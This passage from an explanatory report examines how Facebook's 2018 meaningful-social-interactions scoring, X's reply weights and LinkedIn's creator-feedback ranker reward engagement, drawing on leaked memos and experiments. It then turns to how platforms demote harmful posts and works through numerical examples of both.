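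If she comments, she will on average provoke half a significant comment from somebody else, worth 15 points. Her probability of commenting is 0.06, so this adds 0.06 × 15, or 0.90. If she reshares the post, her friends will on average give it 8 likes and 3 significant comments, worth 98 points in total. Her probability of resharing is only 0.02, but this still adds 0.02 × 98, or 1.96.

She has a 20% chance of liking Joe's post about bread, a 1% chance of leaving a significant comment on it, and almost no chance of resharing it. One comment in three gets a reply, so a comment from her adds an average of 10 more points.

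| Part of Nina's score | Tom's post | Joe's bread |
|---|---|---|
| Her own actions | 1.94 | 0.50 |
| What follows if she comments | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| What follows if she reshares | 1.96 | 0.00 |
| Total | 4.80 | 0.60 |

Tom's post was already ahead by a factor of nearly four. The downstream term makes it eight.

The figure for n should include only interactions that happen because Nina acted. If half her friends follow Tom and would have joined in anyway, 98 is too high. A model trained on past records is prone to this error.

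### A quarrel and a consolation

The downstream term looks like a correction for a positive externality, because it gives a post credit for what Nina's friends do after she reshares it. If every interaction made other people better off by the same amount, D times that amount would be the part of e that comes from onward spread.

This scoring can rank a hostile thread as highly as a supportive one. Suppose Cara writes that her dog has died and ten friends tell her how sorry they are. Ten people also comment under Tom's post, some to mock Ruth and the rest to insult the people mocking her. If every comment is long enough, each thread earns 300 points.

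If each kind comment is worth +2 to other people and each hostile one −6, as in the earlier example of family and political posts, then Cara's thread is worth +20 to them and Tom's −60. A Pigouvian adjustment would raise Cara's post in the ranking and lower Tom's, but the downstream term raises both.

It may well raise Tom's more. People tend to offer condolences once and leave, whereas an argument gives both sides a reason to come back, so the expected number of later interactions is probably higher for the argument. The adjustment would then give the largest increase to posts whose scores it should lower.

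Facebook's staff tried to make the measure more selective. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Gizmodo's index of leaked documents by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists a plan to filter bullying, engagement bait and excessive comments out of the measure. In September 2020, Facebook told employees that it would stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments.

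Changes like the planned cut in the "angry" reaction to zero could do little by themselves. Someone who clicked "angry" and then wrote a six-word insult would have added 31.5 points at the old value and 30 at the new one, assuming the comment was still worth 30. Metz also quotes a July 2020 internal proposal in which staff, after talking to the communications department, chose between 0 and 0.5 partly by which would be more "externally defendable".

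Reactions are ambiguous as well. A Facebook employee wrote in December 2019 that people in Myanmar took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult. At the time, Facebook's ranking counted a "haha" the same as any other reaction.

### More comments, but not everywhere

According to Hagey and Horwitz, tests from August 2018 indicated that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people who used Facebook each day. People also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

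The sources disagree about how MSI affected the time people spent on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz report that it fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz cites a research note from November 2019 according to which MSI increased the time people spent looking at their News Feeds in 2018. Both could be true if people spent less time on other parts of Facebook, but neither Metz nor Hagey and Horwitz report this.

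The results also varied by country. In April 2018 Facebook found that the new ranking was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. By the end of September it had chosen 11 countries where it would mix MSI with more video. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased how often people opened the app.

Facebook repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, and many felt that their feeds had got worse. This is probably the most useful early warning in the documents, because it came from asking people rather than counting what they did. But these were viewers' opinions of their own feeds, which don't show how someone in Ruth's position was affected.

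### BuzzFeed and the political parties

In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain. One BuzzFeed post, a list of things that almost all white people are supposedly guilty of saying, had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. In many of the comments, people criticized BuzzFeed for publishing the list or argued with one another about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care were doing poorly.

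If all 16,000 comments had been between strangers and long enough to be significant, they would have earned 9 points each. That is 144,000 points in total, as many as 144,000 likes from friends would have earned.

Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He had an interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed depended on traffic from Facebook and its traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. But he was complaining that BuzzFeed's most divisive work did too well, which would have been an odd thing to invent. Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously and wrote in a memo that their approach had had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

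Another Facebook researcher followed it up that November in a memo that Metz describes. Links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The researcher also looked at 13 other popular publishers and sites and found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. An upsetting story could attract both clicks and negative comments, so the pattern doesn't prove that the comments caused the clicks. Whether they did may not matter much to a publisher deciding what to write next.

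Political parties told Facebook something similar. In an internal report from April 2019, two researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had shifted their policies toward positions that did better on Facebook.

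These are the parties' own explanations of their behaviour, and blaming the algorithm is convenient for them. The Polish figure is a single team's estimate. The timing also makes some of the evidence hard to attribute to the MSI change. Hagey and Horwitz cite research by Constella Intelligence, a risk protection firm, which found that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics rose by 43% over 15 months. But that period begins with the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, which could have produced a good deal of abuse under any ranker. Brad Parscale, who ran the digital side of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, said he saw political videos doing worse as early as mid-2017, before the MSI change.

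Still, the parties in several countries and the American publisher described the same incentive, the one the points would create. I expect some of the shift to be real, though I won't estimate how much.

### Taking the downstream term out

Facebook's data scientists came to suspect reshares in particular, writing in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among them. In April 2019 one of the data scientists proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", which reach viewers who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. The team later focused on downstream MSI (meaningful social interactions).

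Early tests indicated that reducing the term for civic and health posts helped limit false content, and Facebook made the change for those two categories in spring 2020. Cameron and colleagues list a launch note titled "Replacing Downstream Impact for Civic and Health", so the company may have replaced the term with something else.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, took a broader version to Zuckerberg. In April 2020 she reported that he was open to testing it but didn't think Facebook could "go broad", and she added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." That condition was hard for this change to meet, because the downstream term was meant to produce more MSI and removing it would probably reduce MSI. The metric also counted in full the hostile comments that the change was supposed to reduce.

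The team behind *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked internal note, proposed going further in countries at risk of violence. The note has a March date but no year, and it is probably from 2021, because it treats the civic and health change as already in place. The experiment would run for a month in most of the countries in Facebook's highest risk tier, leaving out the United States. It would compare three measures:

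- slowing down posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares
- demoting posts that had already been reshared at least twice
- removing the downstream share term for all posts, whatever their subject

One reason for removing it everywhere was that Facebook could apply the existing change only to posts its software recognized as civic or health-related, and in many of these countries the software missed a lot of them. A rule that applies regardless of a post's subject avoids that problem. The team also thought such rules were easier to defend, since Facebook wouldn't have to judge individual posts.

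The drawback is that the rule treats all downstream interactions as worthless, so Cara's condolences lose their bonus along with the insults. The team planned to monitor "essential content" as well as inflammatory posts and misinformation, presumably to see how much of value would be lost.

The note is a plan and gives no results for the comparison. One employee commented that Facebook had already demoted deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and had found this effective against inflammatory content.

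Even a completed test might have understated the benefit if Facebook assigned users to it individually, which the note doesn't specify. Each of the three measures would have applied to about 1% of users. Suppose each view of an inflammatory post normally leads to 0.5 further views through sharing, and removing the term makes a feed 20% less likely to show each shared copy. Users in the test would see 20% fewer shared copies, because nearly everybody around them would go on sharing as before. With a full launch, each view would lead to 0.4 further views at every step, so a thousand original views would lead to 667 shared views instead of 1,000, a drop of a third.

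### Facebook's replies, and what the leak leaves open

Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, responded to the Journal, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. This is true, but Facebook's own staff had claimed only that the change rewarded divisive posts and that publishers and political parties had noticed.

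Lars Backstrom, the vice-president in charge of the ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any optimization in some way, and that Facebook had a team to find and limit the damage. In August 2021 the company had announced wider tests of a feed that put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Backstrom explained that the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

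A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because Facebook had already been counting likes, comments and shares. She said that before the launch, the company had tested three strengths of the new scale on some users.

The leaked documents are good evidence of what employees believed and proposed, but weaker evidence of how much harm the ranking did. Cameron and colleagues describe the record as fragmented, and Gizmodo withheld two parts of a series of notes on the MSI metric because they contained sensitive information. A memo raising concerns may also present only one side of an argument. When one employee wrote that ranking encouraged weaker friendships and let bad content spread further, colleagues disagreed in the comments.

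The Markup, a news organization whose figures came from tracking what a panel of Facebook users saw, identifies the number of people harmed as a central question raised by the leak. The published accounts also don't weigh the consolation and advice people received against the abuse. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether the 2018 change lowered total welfare, only that it had bad effects that Facebook knew about.

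The 2018 points may not describe Facebook today. By 2021 the score also used the survey answers that Lada and colleagues describe. That October, the Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company continually updated the MSI formula using research and user feedback. Both statements are about five years old, and neither gives current weights or establishes whether the score still includes any downstream term.

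### Replies on X

Twitter's 2023 formula had a much simpler downstream term, the large weight on a reply that the post's author then answered. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the weights after a revision that year. An earlier set, which CSMaP took from a file in the published code, weighted a plain reply twice as heavily as the revised set did.

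| Predicted action | Earlier 2023 weights | Revised 2023 weights | August 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 27 | 13.5 | 5, or 20 for an original post between people who follow each other |
| Reply that the author then responds to | 75 | 75 | No such term in X's documentation |

With the revised weights, Nina's 6% chance of replying to Tom is worth 0.06 × 13.5, or 0.81. If Tom responds to one reply in five, the author-response term adds 0.06 × 0.2 × 75, or 0.90. If he responds to every reply, it adds 4.50. This favours people who talk to their readers over celebrities who never do, which seems sensible, but it also favours people who enjoy arguing with their readers.

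Facebook introduced a related rule in 2019 for comments on public posts. Shen explained in *Making Public Comments More Meaningful* that Facebook would show a comment more prominently if the original poster had interacted with it or if it came from one of the poster's friends. That rule used past interactions, and it ordered the comments under a post, not the posts in a feed.

X's documentation of May 2026 omits the author-response term, as did the version X published in January. Both gave the formula without numbers. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"; Antipov, 2026) reports that X added a file with its working weights on 13 August. The August code predicts about sixty things, while the documentation lists only fifteen, so the term's absence from the documentation alone doesn't prove that it is gone. But the only special treatment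 of replies that *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes in that code is a bonus for friends.

That bonus, which raises the reply weight from 5 to 20, is the closest thing to a replacement for the old term, though X hasn't presented it as one. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave a different reason for it in a post quoted by 404 Media. He wrote that the reply predictor had contributed the most to people seeing ragebait, because angry replies brought them more of it, and that X had therefore given the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts. Going by the code, the bonus adds 15 to the weight rather than multiplying it by 15, so the boost is fourfold.

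So X now uses the relationship as a sign of whether a conversation will be good. Facebook did much the same when it counted strangers' interactions at 0.3. X has no term for how the friend's other readers will respond. It also slightly discourages onward spread, because a reply or repost from an account the viewer follows keeps only 75% of its score. Copying a link has a weight of 20, but this counts only Nina's own action.

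Outsiders can examine X's ranker far more easily than they could examine Facebook's. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said in an interview excerpted by Slashdot that people can even run it themselves. They could see how often the friend bonus raises an argument in the ranking, but they would still need user data to learn how the argument affected people.

With the August weights and none of the later adjustments, Nina's score for Tom's post was about 0.297 and her score for Joe's bread post was 0.15. If she and Joe follow each other but Tom doesn't follow her, the bonus raises Joe's post to 0.30, just enough to put it first. If Tom also follows her back, his post about Ruth rises to 1.20.

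## Directing feedback to people who might stop posting

X's friend bonus counts Nina's reply to Joe as something she enjoys. The reply may also determine whether Joe posts again, and if he does, his other readers benefit too.

*Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (Lada, Liu and colleagues at Facebook, 2022) sets out this problem with two viewers, two creators and two periods. In a version with invented numbers, Nina and Omar each have time to view one post today and one tomorrow. A visiting chef's post is worth 1 to either of them, but he won't post tomorrow whatever happens. Joe's post is worth 0.6, and he will post again tomorrow only if somebody responds to him today. Tomorrow's enjoyment counts half as much as today's.

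If Nina and Omar both see the chef's post, the total is 2. If the ranker shows Nina Joe's post instead, she loses 0.4 today and gains 0.3 tomorrow, a net loss of 0.1. Omar still sees the chef's post today and also gains 0.3 tomorrow, so the total rises to 2.2. A ranker that counted only Nina's value, today and tomorrow, would still show her the chef's post, because it would leave out Omar's gain of 0.3, which is the externality.

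### Whether feedback keeps people posting

People who get a lot of comments tend to post a lot, but that could be because good writers attract comments. Eckles, Kizilcec and Bakshy (2016), in *Estimating peer effects in networks with peer encouragement designs*, used a randomized experiment on Facebook to test whether the comments themselves lead people to post more. Facebook randomly assigned each person in the experiment a layout for their posts in friends' feeds. Under some people's posts, friends saw an open comment box, while under others they had to click first. Facebook also either displayed earlier comments or showed only how many there were. Nina might therefore see an open box under Joe's post and none under Cara's.

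People who received more feedback because of the layout then posted more and gave more feedback to others. When Eckles and colleagues estimated these effects from ordinary records instead, the estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The layout may have changed the content and timing of comments as well as their number, so the effect may not come entirely from quantity.

On Reddit, Srinivasan (2023) had bots add AI-written comments to randomly chosen posts. According to Munger's *On Social Media, Demand Slopes Upwards*, adding three comments led people to write 15% more posts. Higher-quality comments had a larger effect, and the first few comments mattered most.

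*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) describes the largest experiment, which Twitter ran in September 2021. For two weeks, the company multiplied the ranking scores of 1.6 million users' tweets by 16 and left the scores of 3.2 million other users' tweets unchanged. The boosted users averaged 724 likes, replies and retweets, against 269 in the control group. The median was 8 in both groups, so most of the extra engagement went to a minority. Over the next two weeks, boosted users spent about six minutes more on Twitter, an increase of 1%.

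Dividing six minutes by the extra engagement gives 0.8 seconds per like, reply or retweet. When Mummalaneni and colleagues let the response vary between people, the average was 8.4 seconds, and for the most responsive 1% it was over two minutes. The first figure is probably smaller because it mostly reflects popular accounts, which gained thousands of likes and may hardly have noticed one more. The most responsive users had older accounts and more followers than average but used Twitter less regularly.

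Two other companies ran similar experiments. Facebook boosted a random 2% of creators among their own followers. *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, by Hu, Huang and Zhang, describes how a short-video app in Asia did the same for small creators, those with fewer than a thousand followers.

| Experiment | Change in attention | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook (Lada and colleagues) | 26% more likes, 9% more comments | 0.19% more posts |
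| Short-video app (Hu and colleagues) | 266% more exposure | 5.87% more videos |
| Twitter (Mummalaneni and colleagues) | 170% more engagement on average | 1% more time on Twitter |
| Reddit (Munger, on Srinivasan) | Three extra comments | 15% more posts |

Feedback seems to make people post more, but the average effect is small for creators who already have an audience. Three comments may be a lot for an ordinary Reddit post, whereas many of Facebook's creators were professionals.

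These experiments also favoured a few creators over everyone else. If Twitter had multiplied every score by 16, every feed would have stayed in the same order. A rule applied to the whole service mostly moves feedback from some creators to others, so it raises posting only if the creators who gain feedback respond more than those who lose it.

### LinkedIn's rule

LinkedIn built a ranker to do this. An early proposal, *Social Incentive Optimization in Online Social Networks* (2017), aimed to encourage people to share more without much loss of engagement in the feed. Tu, Lo and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback Shaping*, describe a later version that the company fully deployed. In this report's notation, its score is

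s(i,k) = α × v(i,k) + (1 − α) × p(i,k) × C

where v(i,k) is the post's value to viewer i, p(i,k) is the chance that the viewer likes, comments on or reshares it, and C is the value of that response to the creator. A lower α puts more weight on creators. Dividing the formula by α doesn't change the order of the posts, and it gives v + λe, with λ = (1 − α)/α and e = p × C. So this is the corrected score for a company that maximizes value to viewers subject to a floor on value to creators.

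LinkedIn's first rule for C was

C = exp(−expected feedback)

A creator who expects no feedback has a C of 1. C falls to 0.37 with one expected response, 0.05 with three, and about 0.00005 with ten. The rule therefore helps people who are getting almost no responses and has practically no effect for everyone else.

Suppose α is 0.8. Tom's post is worth 0.30 to Nina, she has a 10% chance of responding, and he expects three responses without hers. His post scores 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.241. Joe's post is worth 0.26 to her, she has a 20% chance of responding, and he expects no other responses. His post scores 0.208 + 0.040, or 0.248, so it ranks first. If Joe expected one other response, his post's score would drop to 0.223 and Tom's would rank first.

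The first rule assumes that everyone with the same expected feedback needs encouragement equally. Joe might have a 10% chance of posting next week if nobody responds and a 13% chance if one person does. Cara might have a 1% chance either way. Both have a C of 1, even though a response would make only Joe more likely to post.

The later model estimates how much one more unit of feedback raises the chance of posting:

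C = P(posts next week, with one more response) − P(posts next week, without it)

This gives Joe a C of 0.03 and Cara a C of 0. Tu and colleagues trained the model on a month of records, using each person's profile, activity and feedback to predict whether they would post in the following week. The estimates for people who rarely post were erratic, so the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's results:

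C = exp(τ × expected feedback + b)

Here b sets how much the person responds to the first bit of feedback, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades. The first rule is the special case where τ is −1 and b is 0 for everyone.

People who visited LinkedIn monthly were considerably more sensitive to feedback than daily or weekly visitors. People who hadn't contributed anything for four weeks were also considerably more sensitive than those who had. This fits the Twitter finding that irregular users respond most.

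The fitted formula uses an exponential, which is always positive, so it cannot represent feedback that makes someone less likely to post. It also counts a like, a kind comment and an insult equally. Tu and colleagues mention separating likes, comments and reshares as future work.

### What changed for creators

LinkedIn could measure some effects with an ordinary A/B test. Packt's *Creator-Side Optimization* describes one such metric, "first likes given", which counts how often a viewer likes a post that had no likes. To see whether creators then behaved differently, the company ran ego-cluster experiments, which changed the feeds of a creator's contacts and measured the creator's behavior. The new rule applied to every post in those feeds, so the creators, unlike the boosted users on Twitter, faced the same competition as they would after a full launch.

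The table gives the results with p-values in brackets.

| Creators' behaviour | First rule, compared with no creator term | Later model, compared with first rule |
|---|---|---|
| Creators retained from the previous period (weekly) | +5.26% (0.02) | +3.5% (0.19) |
| Public contributors who got a response (daily) | Not reported | +4.9% (0.03) |
| Likes, comments and shares on mobile | +4.99% (0.01) | Not significant |
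| Likes, comments and shares on desktop | Not significant | +9.72% (0.03) |
| People who commented (weekly) | Not significant | +2.98% (0.04) |
| Total reshares | Not significant | +12.04% (0.04) |

The 5.26% rise in retained creators is the best evidence that the first rule kept people posting. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, is roughly 1% to 10%. The interval for the later model's additional 3.5% rise is about −2% to 9%, so it may have kept more people posting or made no difference.

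An experiment this imprecise would reliably detect only an effect of about 6% or more. When the true effect is smaller, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large. With six metrics, a strict correction for multiple comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.008, and none of the later model's results comes close. That correction is probably too strict, because these metrics tend to move together. But the first rule raised activity only on mobile, and the later model raised it only on desktop. This difference has no obvious cause and could plausibly be due to chance.

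The rise in the number of contributors who got a response is easier to believe, since the ranker was directly optimized to get them responses. It doesn't show that the responses made them post more.

### Sensitivity from records or from experiments

The later model also uses records to estimate how sensitive people are to feedback, which Eckles and colleagues warned about. For example, someone who announces a new job on LinkedIn may receive fifty congratulations and spend the week posting about the job, but would have posted as much without them. Tu and colleagues acknowledge this risk but do not address it.

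If the records exaggerated everyone's sensitivity tenfold, it would do no harm, because LinkedIn chooses α by experiment and could choose a higher one. An error that varies between people matters more, because the ranker would then send feedback to people who have just changed jobs at the expense of people who are about to stop posting.

Facebook used its boosting experiment instead. Lada and colleagues trained one model to predict the behaviour of boosted creators and another to predict that of the control group. They subtracted the second prediction from the first for each creator, then trained a third model to predict the difference from features such as audience size. When they split creators by the model's most important feature, the boost raised posting by 1.5% (±1.1) in one group and 0.11% (±0.17) in the other. Some creators therefore seem to respond more than others, but the size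 of the difference is uncertain.

Facebook put these scores into its ranker. It gave a small group of creators the average score and retrained the model on that group, about once a week in the deployed versions. In another version, it used the scores to judge proposed changes instead of putting them in the ranker, giving more weight to feedback that went to responsive creators.

### When creators need a minimum audience

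The LinkedIn and Facebook scores assume that each response makes a creator slightly more likely to keep posting. *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) instead studies a model in which creators leave for good if their audience falls below a threshold.

Their example has six viewers and three creators, who could be writing about bread, gardening and bees. Each creator needs two viewers a week. The table uses one possible set of values.

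| Viewer | Everyone's favourite, first week | Everyone's favourite, after the bee writer leaves | Keeping all three creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bread, 2 | Bread, 2 | Bread, 2 |
| 2 | Bread, 2 | Bread, 2 | Bread, 2 |
| 3 | Bread, 1.1 | Bread, 1.1 | Gardening, 0.9 |
| 4 | Gardening, 2 | Gardening, 2 | Gardening, 2 |
| 5 | Gardening, 1.1 | Gardening, 1.1 | Bees, 0.9 |
| 6 | Bees, 2 | Gardening, 0 | Bees, 2 |
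| Total | 10.2 | 8.2 | 9.8 |

Giving all viewers their favourite is best for one week. But the bee writer then has only one viewer and leaves, and Viewer 6 gets nothing of value from then on. To keep the bee writer, the ranker has to move Viewer 5, who likes bees almost as much as gardening. The gardener then has too few viewers, so Viewer 3 has to move as well. Viewers 3 and 5 each lose 0.2 a week, and Viewer 6 keeps 2. Compared with giving everyone their favourite, total value is 0.4 lower in the first week and 1.6 higher in every later week.

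No objective here mentions creators' welfare. Their survival matters only because viewers want to read them.

The ranker has to move both viewers, just as Nina and Omar had to join the gardening thread together. If it moves only Viewer 5, the gardener leaves, and if it moves only Viewer 3, the bee writer leaves. In either case the weekly total settles at 8.0, which is lower than if the ranker had moved neither. Moving both raises the total to 9.8. Mladenov and colleagues therefore choose the set of creators and the matches together, requiring that every creator they recommend gets enough viewers. Solving this problem exactly is intractable on a large service, so they use approximations.

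Sometimes most of the loss falls on one viewer. In another of their examples, again with values filled in, keeping a creator gives nine viewers 0.1 each while a tenth loses 0.8, so total welfare rises by only 0.1. The nine would otherwise get nothing, so the case for the change would be stronger under a function that gives more weight to the worst-off than under a plain sum.

The model assumes that the ranker knows everyone's tastes and each creator's threshold, and that nobody replaces a creator who leaves. If another bee writer would start posting a week later, the subsidy achieves much less. The experiments above report average responses, so they don't reveal any creator's threshold.

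### The cost to viewers

LinkedIn limited the harm to viewers by testing values of α on them. For the first rule, it picked a value that left their engagement about the same. With the later model, engagement rose slightly. At one setting, 0.47% more people liked, commented on or shared something. Part of this gain may be an artefact. The chance of a response counts in both halves of the score, so adding the creator term also promotes posts that viewers are likely to respond to.

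The short-video app measured more directly how much viewing time it lost by showing small creators' videos. In a separate experiment on viewers, it removed half of those videos from the pool that the ranker chose from, and viewers spent 0.33% more time watching on average. Hu and colleagues found that less active viewers watched more, while active viewers, who account for most of the viewing and like variety, watched less.

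Taken at face value, this weakens the case for encouraging small creators, since their extra posts may reduce total viewing. But a ranker that perfectly maximized viewing time would never do worse with more videos to choose from, so the app's ranker must have been showing some viewers small creators' videos that they didn't much want, either by mistake or to help the creators. A better ranker might show those videos only to active viewers.

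### Whether posting more is good for the creator

Tu and colleagues explicitly assume that people who find value in LinkedIn keep posting, so the chance that a creator posts can be used as a measure of value to that creator. This assumption has some merit. Joe can ignore a like, so if he responds by baking and photographing another loaf, he presumably thinks it worth the trouble.

But someone who gets more feedback may also feel pressure to keep up with it. In the short-video experiment, creators who got more exposure uploaded more videos and replied more to comments on their own work, but nobody asked whether they enjoyed the extra effort. They also gained nearly four times as many new followers as the control group, which many of them probably wanted.

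LinkedIn's rule may also disappoint the people it helps. As Joe's expected feedback rises from zero to three, his C falls from 1 to 0.05 and the ranker stops promoting him. If his readers came mainly because of the promotion, he will lose them just as he has started to expect them.

Feedback may also affect what people choose to post. *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression* (2023) reports an experiment in which participants saw likes and dislikes and said how likely they were to post something similar. Each step up a six-level scale of likes raised the stated likelihood by about 6 points, and each step up the scale of dislikes lowered it by about 5. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than actual posts.

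If Tom is about to stop posting and a few people laughing at Ruth would keep him going, LinkedIn's formula would give him a high C, because it counts his next post as a benefit whatever it contains. A proper externality term would multiply the change in his chance of posting by the value of his next post to other people, which may be negative. Lada and colleagues suggest running further experiments to estimate the quality of what creators produce, but the results they report concern quantity.

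### Who should get the attention

Recent economic theory reaches a different conclusion from LinkedIn about whom to help. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a service that earns money from adverts. Creators want attention and choose how much effort to put into a post. The post's quality is the creator's ability multiplied by that effort. Viewers lose time to everything they watch, including adverts.

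The service can use a viewer's attention to show an advert, which earns money now, or to give a creator a larger audience, which leads the creator to work harder. A better post attracts everyone interested in the subject, and they will sit through more adverts to see it. The service can therefore profit from showing the post to some people who don't think it worth their time. Suppose a gardening video is sent to ten uninterested viewers, leaving each worse off by 0.3, and the extra audience leads its maker to improve it by 0.05 for each of 100 gardeners. The uninterested viewers lose 3 in total and the gardeners gain 5.

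This subsidy goes to able creators, because they produce better work for the same effort. The service in the model excludes creators of low ability, shows those of medium ability mostly to people interested in their subject, and shows the work of the best to other people too. LinkedIn's first rule does nearly the reverse, because LinkedIn aims to get more people to post, while the service in the model aims to get better posts to sell adverts alongside.

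A service that maximizes advertising revenue generally won't choose the ranking that is best for its users. In an earlier draft of *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, Chen, Li and Preuss (2025) compared the most profitable ranking with the one that maximizes welfare. In their model, the most profitable ranking makes creators of middling ability work too hard and viewers spend too long on the service. So even if a company correctly estimates how creators respond to attention, it can leave people worse off by using that estimate to maximize revenue.

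Paying creators can reduce the need to reward them by showing their posts to people who don't want them. In a simple case of the 2026 model, creators below some level of ability receive only exposure. Above that level, exposure stays fixed and the service adds cash. As adverts become more valuable, the service relies more on cash and shows fewer unwanted posts. Chen and colleagues point out that this can be tested, because a service that starts earning more per advert should then pay creators more and make more accurate recommendations. The prediction concerns people who post partly for reward, and the money may not matter to someone like Joe, who mostly wants somebody to notice his bread.

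## Demoting posts for harm to audiences and targets

LinkedIn's rule might encourage Tom to keep posting about Ruth. A service that wants to protect her could remove his post, but the post may not break any of the service's rules. The milder option is to demote the post, which leaves it up but lowers its score so that fewer people see it.

### From a probability to a lower score

A demotion starts with a classifier, a model that reads a post and estimates the probability that it has a harmful trait, such as being a personal attack. The ranker then either multiplies the post's score by a factor m below 1 or subtracts a penalty:

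s′(i,k) = m × s(i,k)

s′(i,k) = s(i,k) − λ h(k)

Here h(k) is the expected harm from one more showing of post k, and λ converts harm into the units of the score.

With X's August 2026 weights, Nina's score was 0.297 for Tom's post and 0.15 for Joe's bread post. Halving the score for Tom's post gives 0.148, just low enough to rank it below Joe's. Omar's score for Tom's post was 0.086, so halving it removes 0.043, less than a third of what Nina's score loses. Yet Ruth suffers about as much when either of them reads the post. A subtracted penalty can be the same for both readers, which makes it closer to a Pigouvian adjustment. Halving also raises a score that is negative. If a third viewer is so likely to report the post that it scores −0.15, halving raises the score to −0.075.

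The attraction of multiplying is that the company doesn't have to express Ruth's distress in likes. To subtract a penalty, it needs an estimate of expected harm:

h(k) = Σₜ pₜ(k) × dₜ × nₜ(k)

where pₜ is the probability that the post has harmful trait t, dₜ is the severity, meaning the loss to each affected person when one more viewer sees the post, and nₜ is the number of people affected. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Tom's post is a personal attack, and an attack costs its target 0.5 units per reader. With one target, the expected harm is 0.3 per showing. A post mocking wheelchair users might cost each of them only 0.001 per reader, but if it affects 2,000 people, the same 60% gives an expected harm of 1.2.

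The classifier supplies only the probability, and it makes mistakes. Suppose Joe jokes that he could murder his oven, and the classifier rates the post as a likely threat. If the post is demoted, Joe loses readers and his friends miss a joke they would have liked, without anyone being protected from harm.

Such errors add up because harmful posts are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are harmful. Demoting any post causes its creator and willing viewers a total loss of 1 unit, even after counting the value of its replacement, and demoting a harmful one prevents 5 units of harm to other people. A classifier that catches 90 of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others demotes 585 posts. That prevents 450 units of harm but causes a loss of 585. With a stricter threshold, the classifier might catch only 60 harmful posts and wrongly flag 1% of the rest, which would prevent 300 units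 of harm and cause a loss of 159. In this example, demoting a flagged post does more good than harm only if the post has more than a one-in-five chance of being harmful.

### What platforms demote in 2026

Virtually every major platform hides or downranks offensive posts that come close to breaking its rules, according to Grüning and Katsaros (2026) in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*. They name Twitter (now X), Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. They also cite a 2018 note in which Mark Zuckerberg described the problem that engagement rises as a post approaches the line of what is allowed, wherever that line is, even when people say afterwards that they disliked the post.

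The companies publish much less about how strongly they demote posts. Grüning and Katsaros point out that most public evidence comes from corporate blog posts and press interviews with few experimental details. Some of it is old, such as a 2021 Facebook help page about covering offensive comments. This evidence shows that demotion is common, but not what thresholds or penalties the large platforms use today. Even X, whose ranking weights are public, does not publish the classifiers it uses to detect rule-breaking.

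Platforms usually don't tell the author or viewers about a demotion, so Joe would probably never learn why his joke did badly. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to notify an author when they remove or demote the author's post.

### Harm to someone who never sees the post

Tom's post can do harm in three ways. Nina may feel worse for having read it. She may also become crueller in her own posts, which would harm her readers. And Ruth suffers whether or not Nina changes.

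Engagement data contain some evidence of the first two harms. Nina might mute Tom or visit less often, and the service can check whether her own comments get nastier. The harm to Ruth barely shows up in these data, because readers can think less of her without clicking on anything, and she may hear about the post at the school gate without opening the app.

A service can use surveys to find out about such harm. It can ask a random sample of users whether anyone attacked them in the past month, which would show how common attacks are but not which posts were responsible. It can also ask readers what they think of the target. This works for large groups such as political parties but isn't practical for one head teacher.

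Reports identify particular posts, but someone has to see a post before reporting it, and by then others have seen it too. In 2022, Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, tested a filter that could hide a comment only after a member had reported it. The filter reduced views of offensive comments by just 12%, and Grüning and Katsaros think the delay is the most likely reason the reduction was so small. Reports also come only from people who see the post, and its target may not be among them.

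Offline outcomes can capture harm to people who have no account. Grüning and Katsaros cite research that linked NetzDG, a German law on illegal content online, to fewer hateful posts and fewer hate crimes. But crimes are rare and have many causes, so although crime figures can help evaluate a national policy, they can't be used to set the penalty for Tom's post.

### Hiding toxic posts

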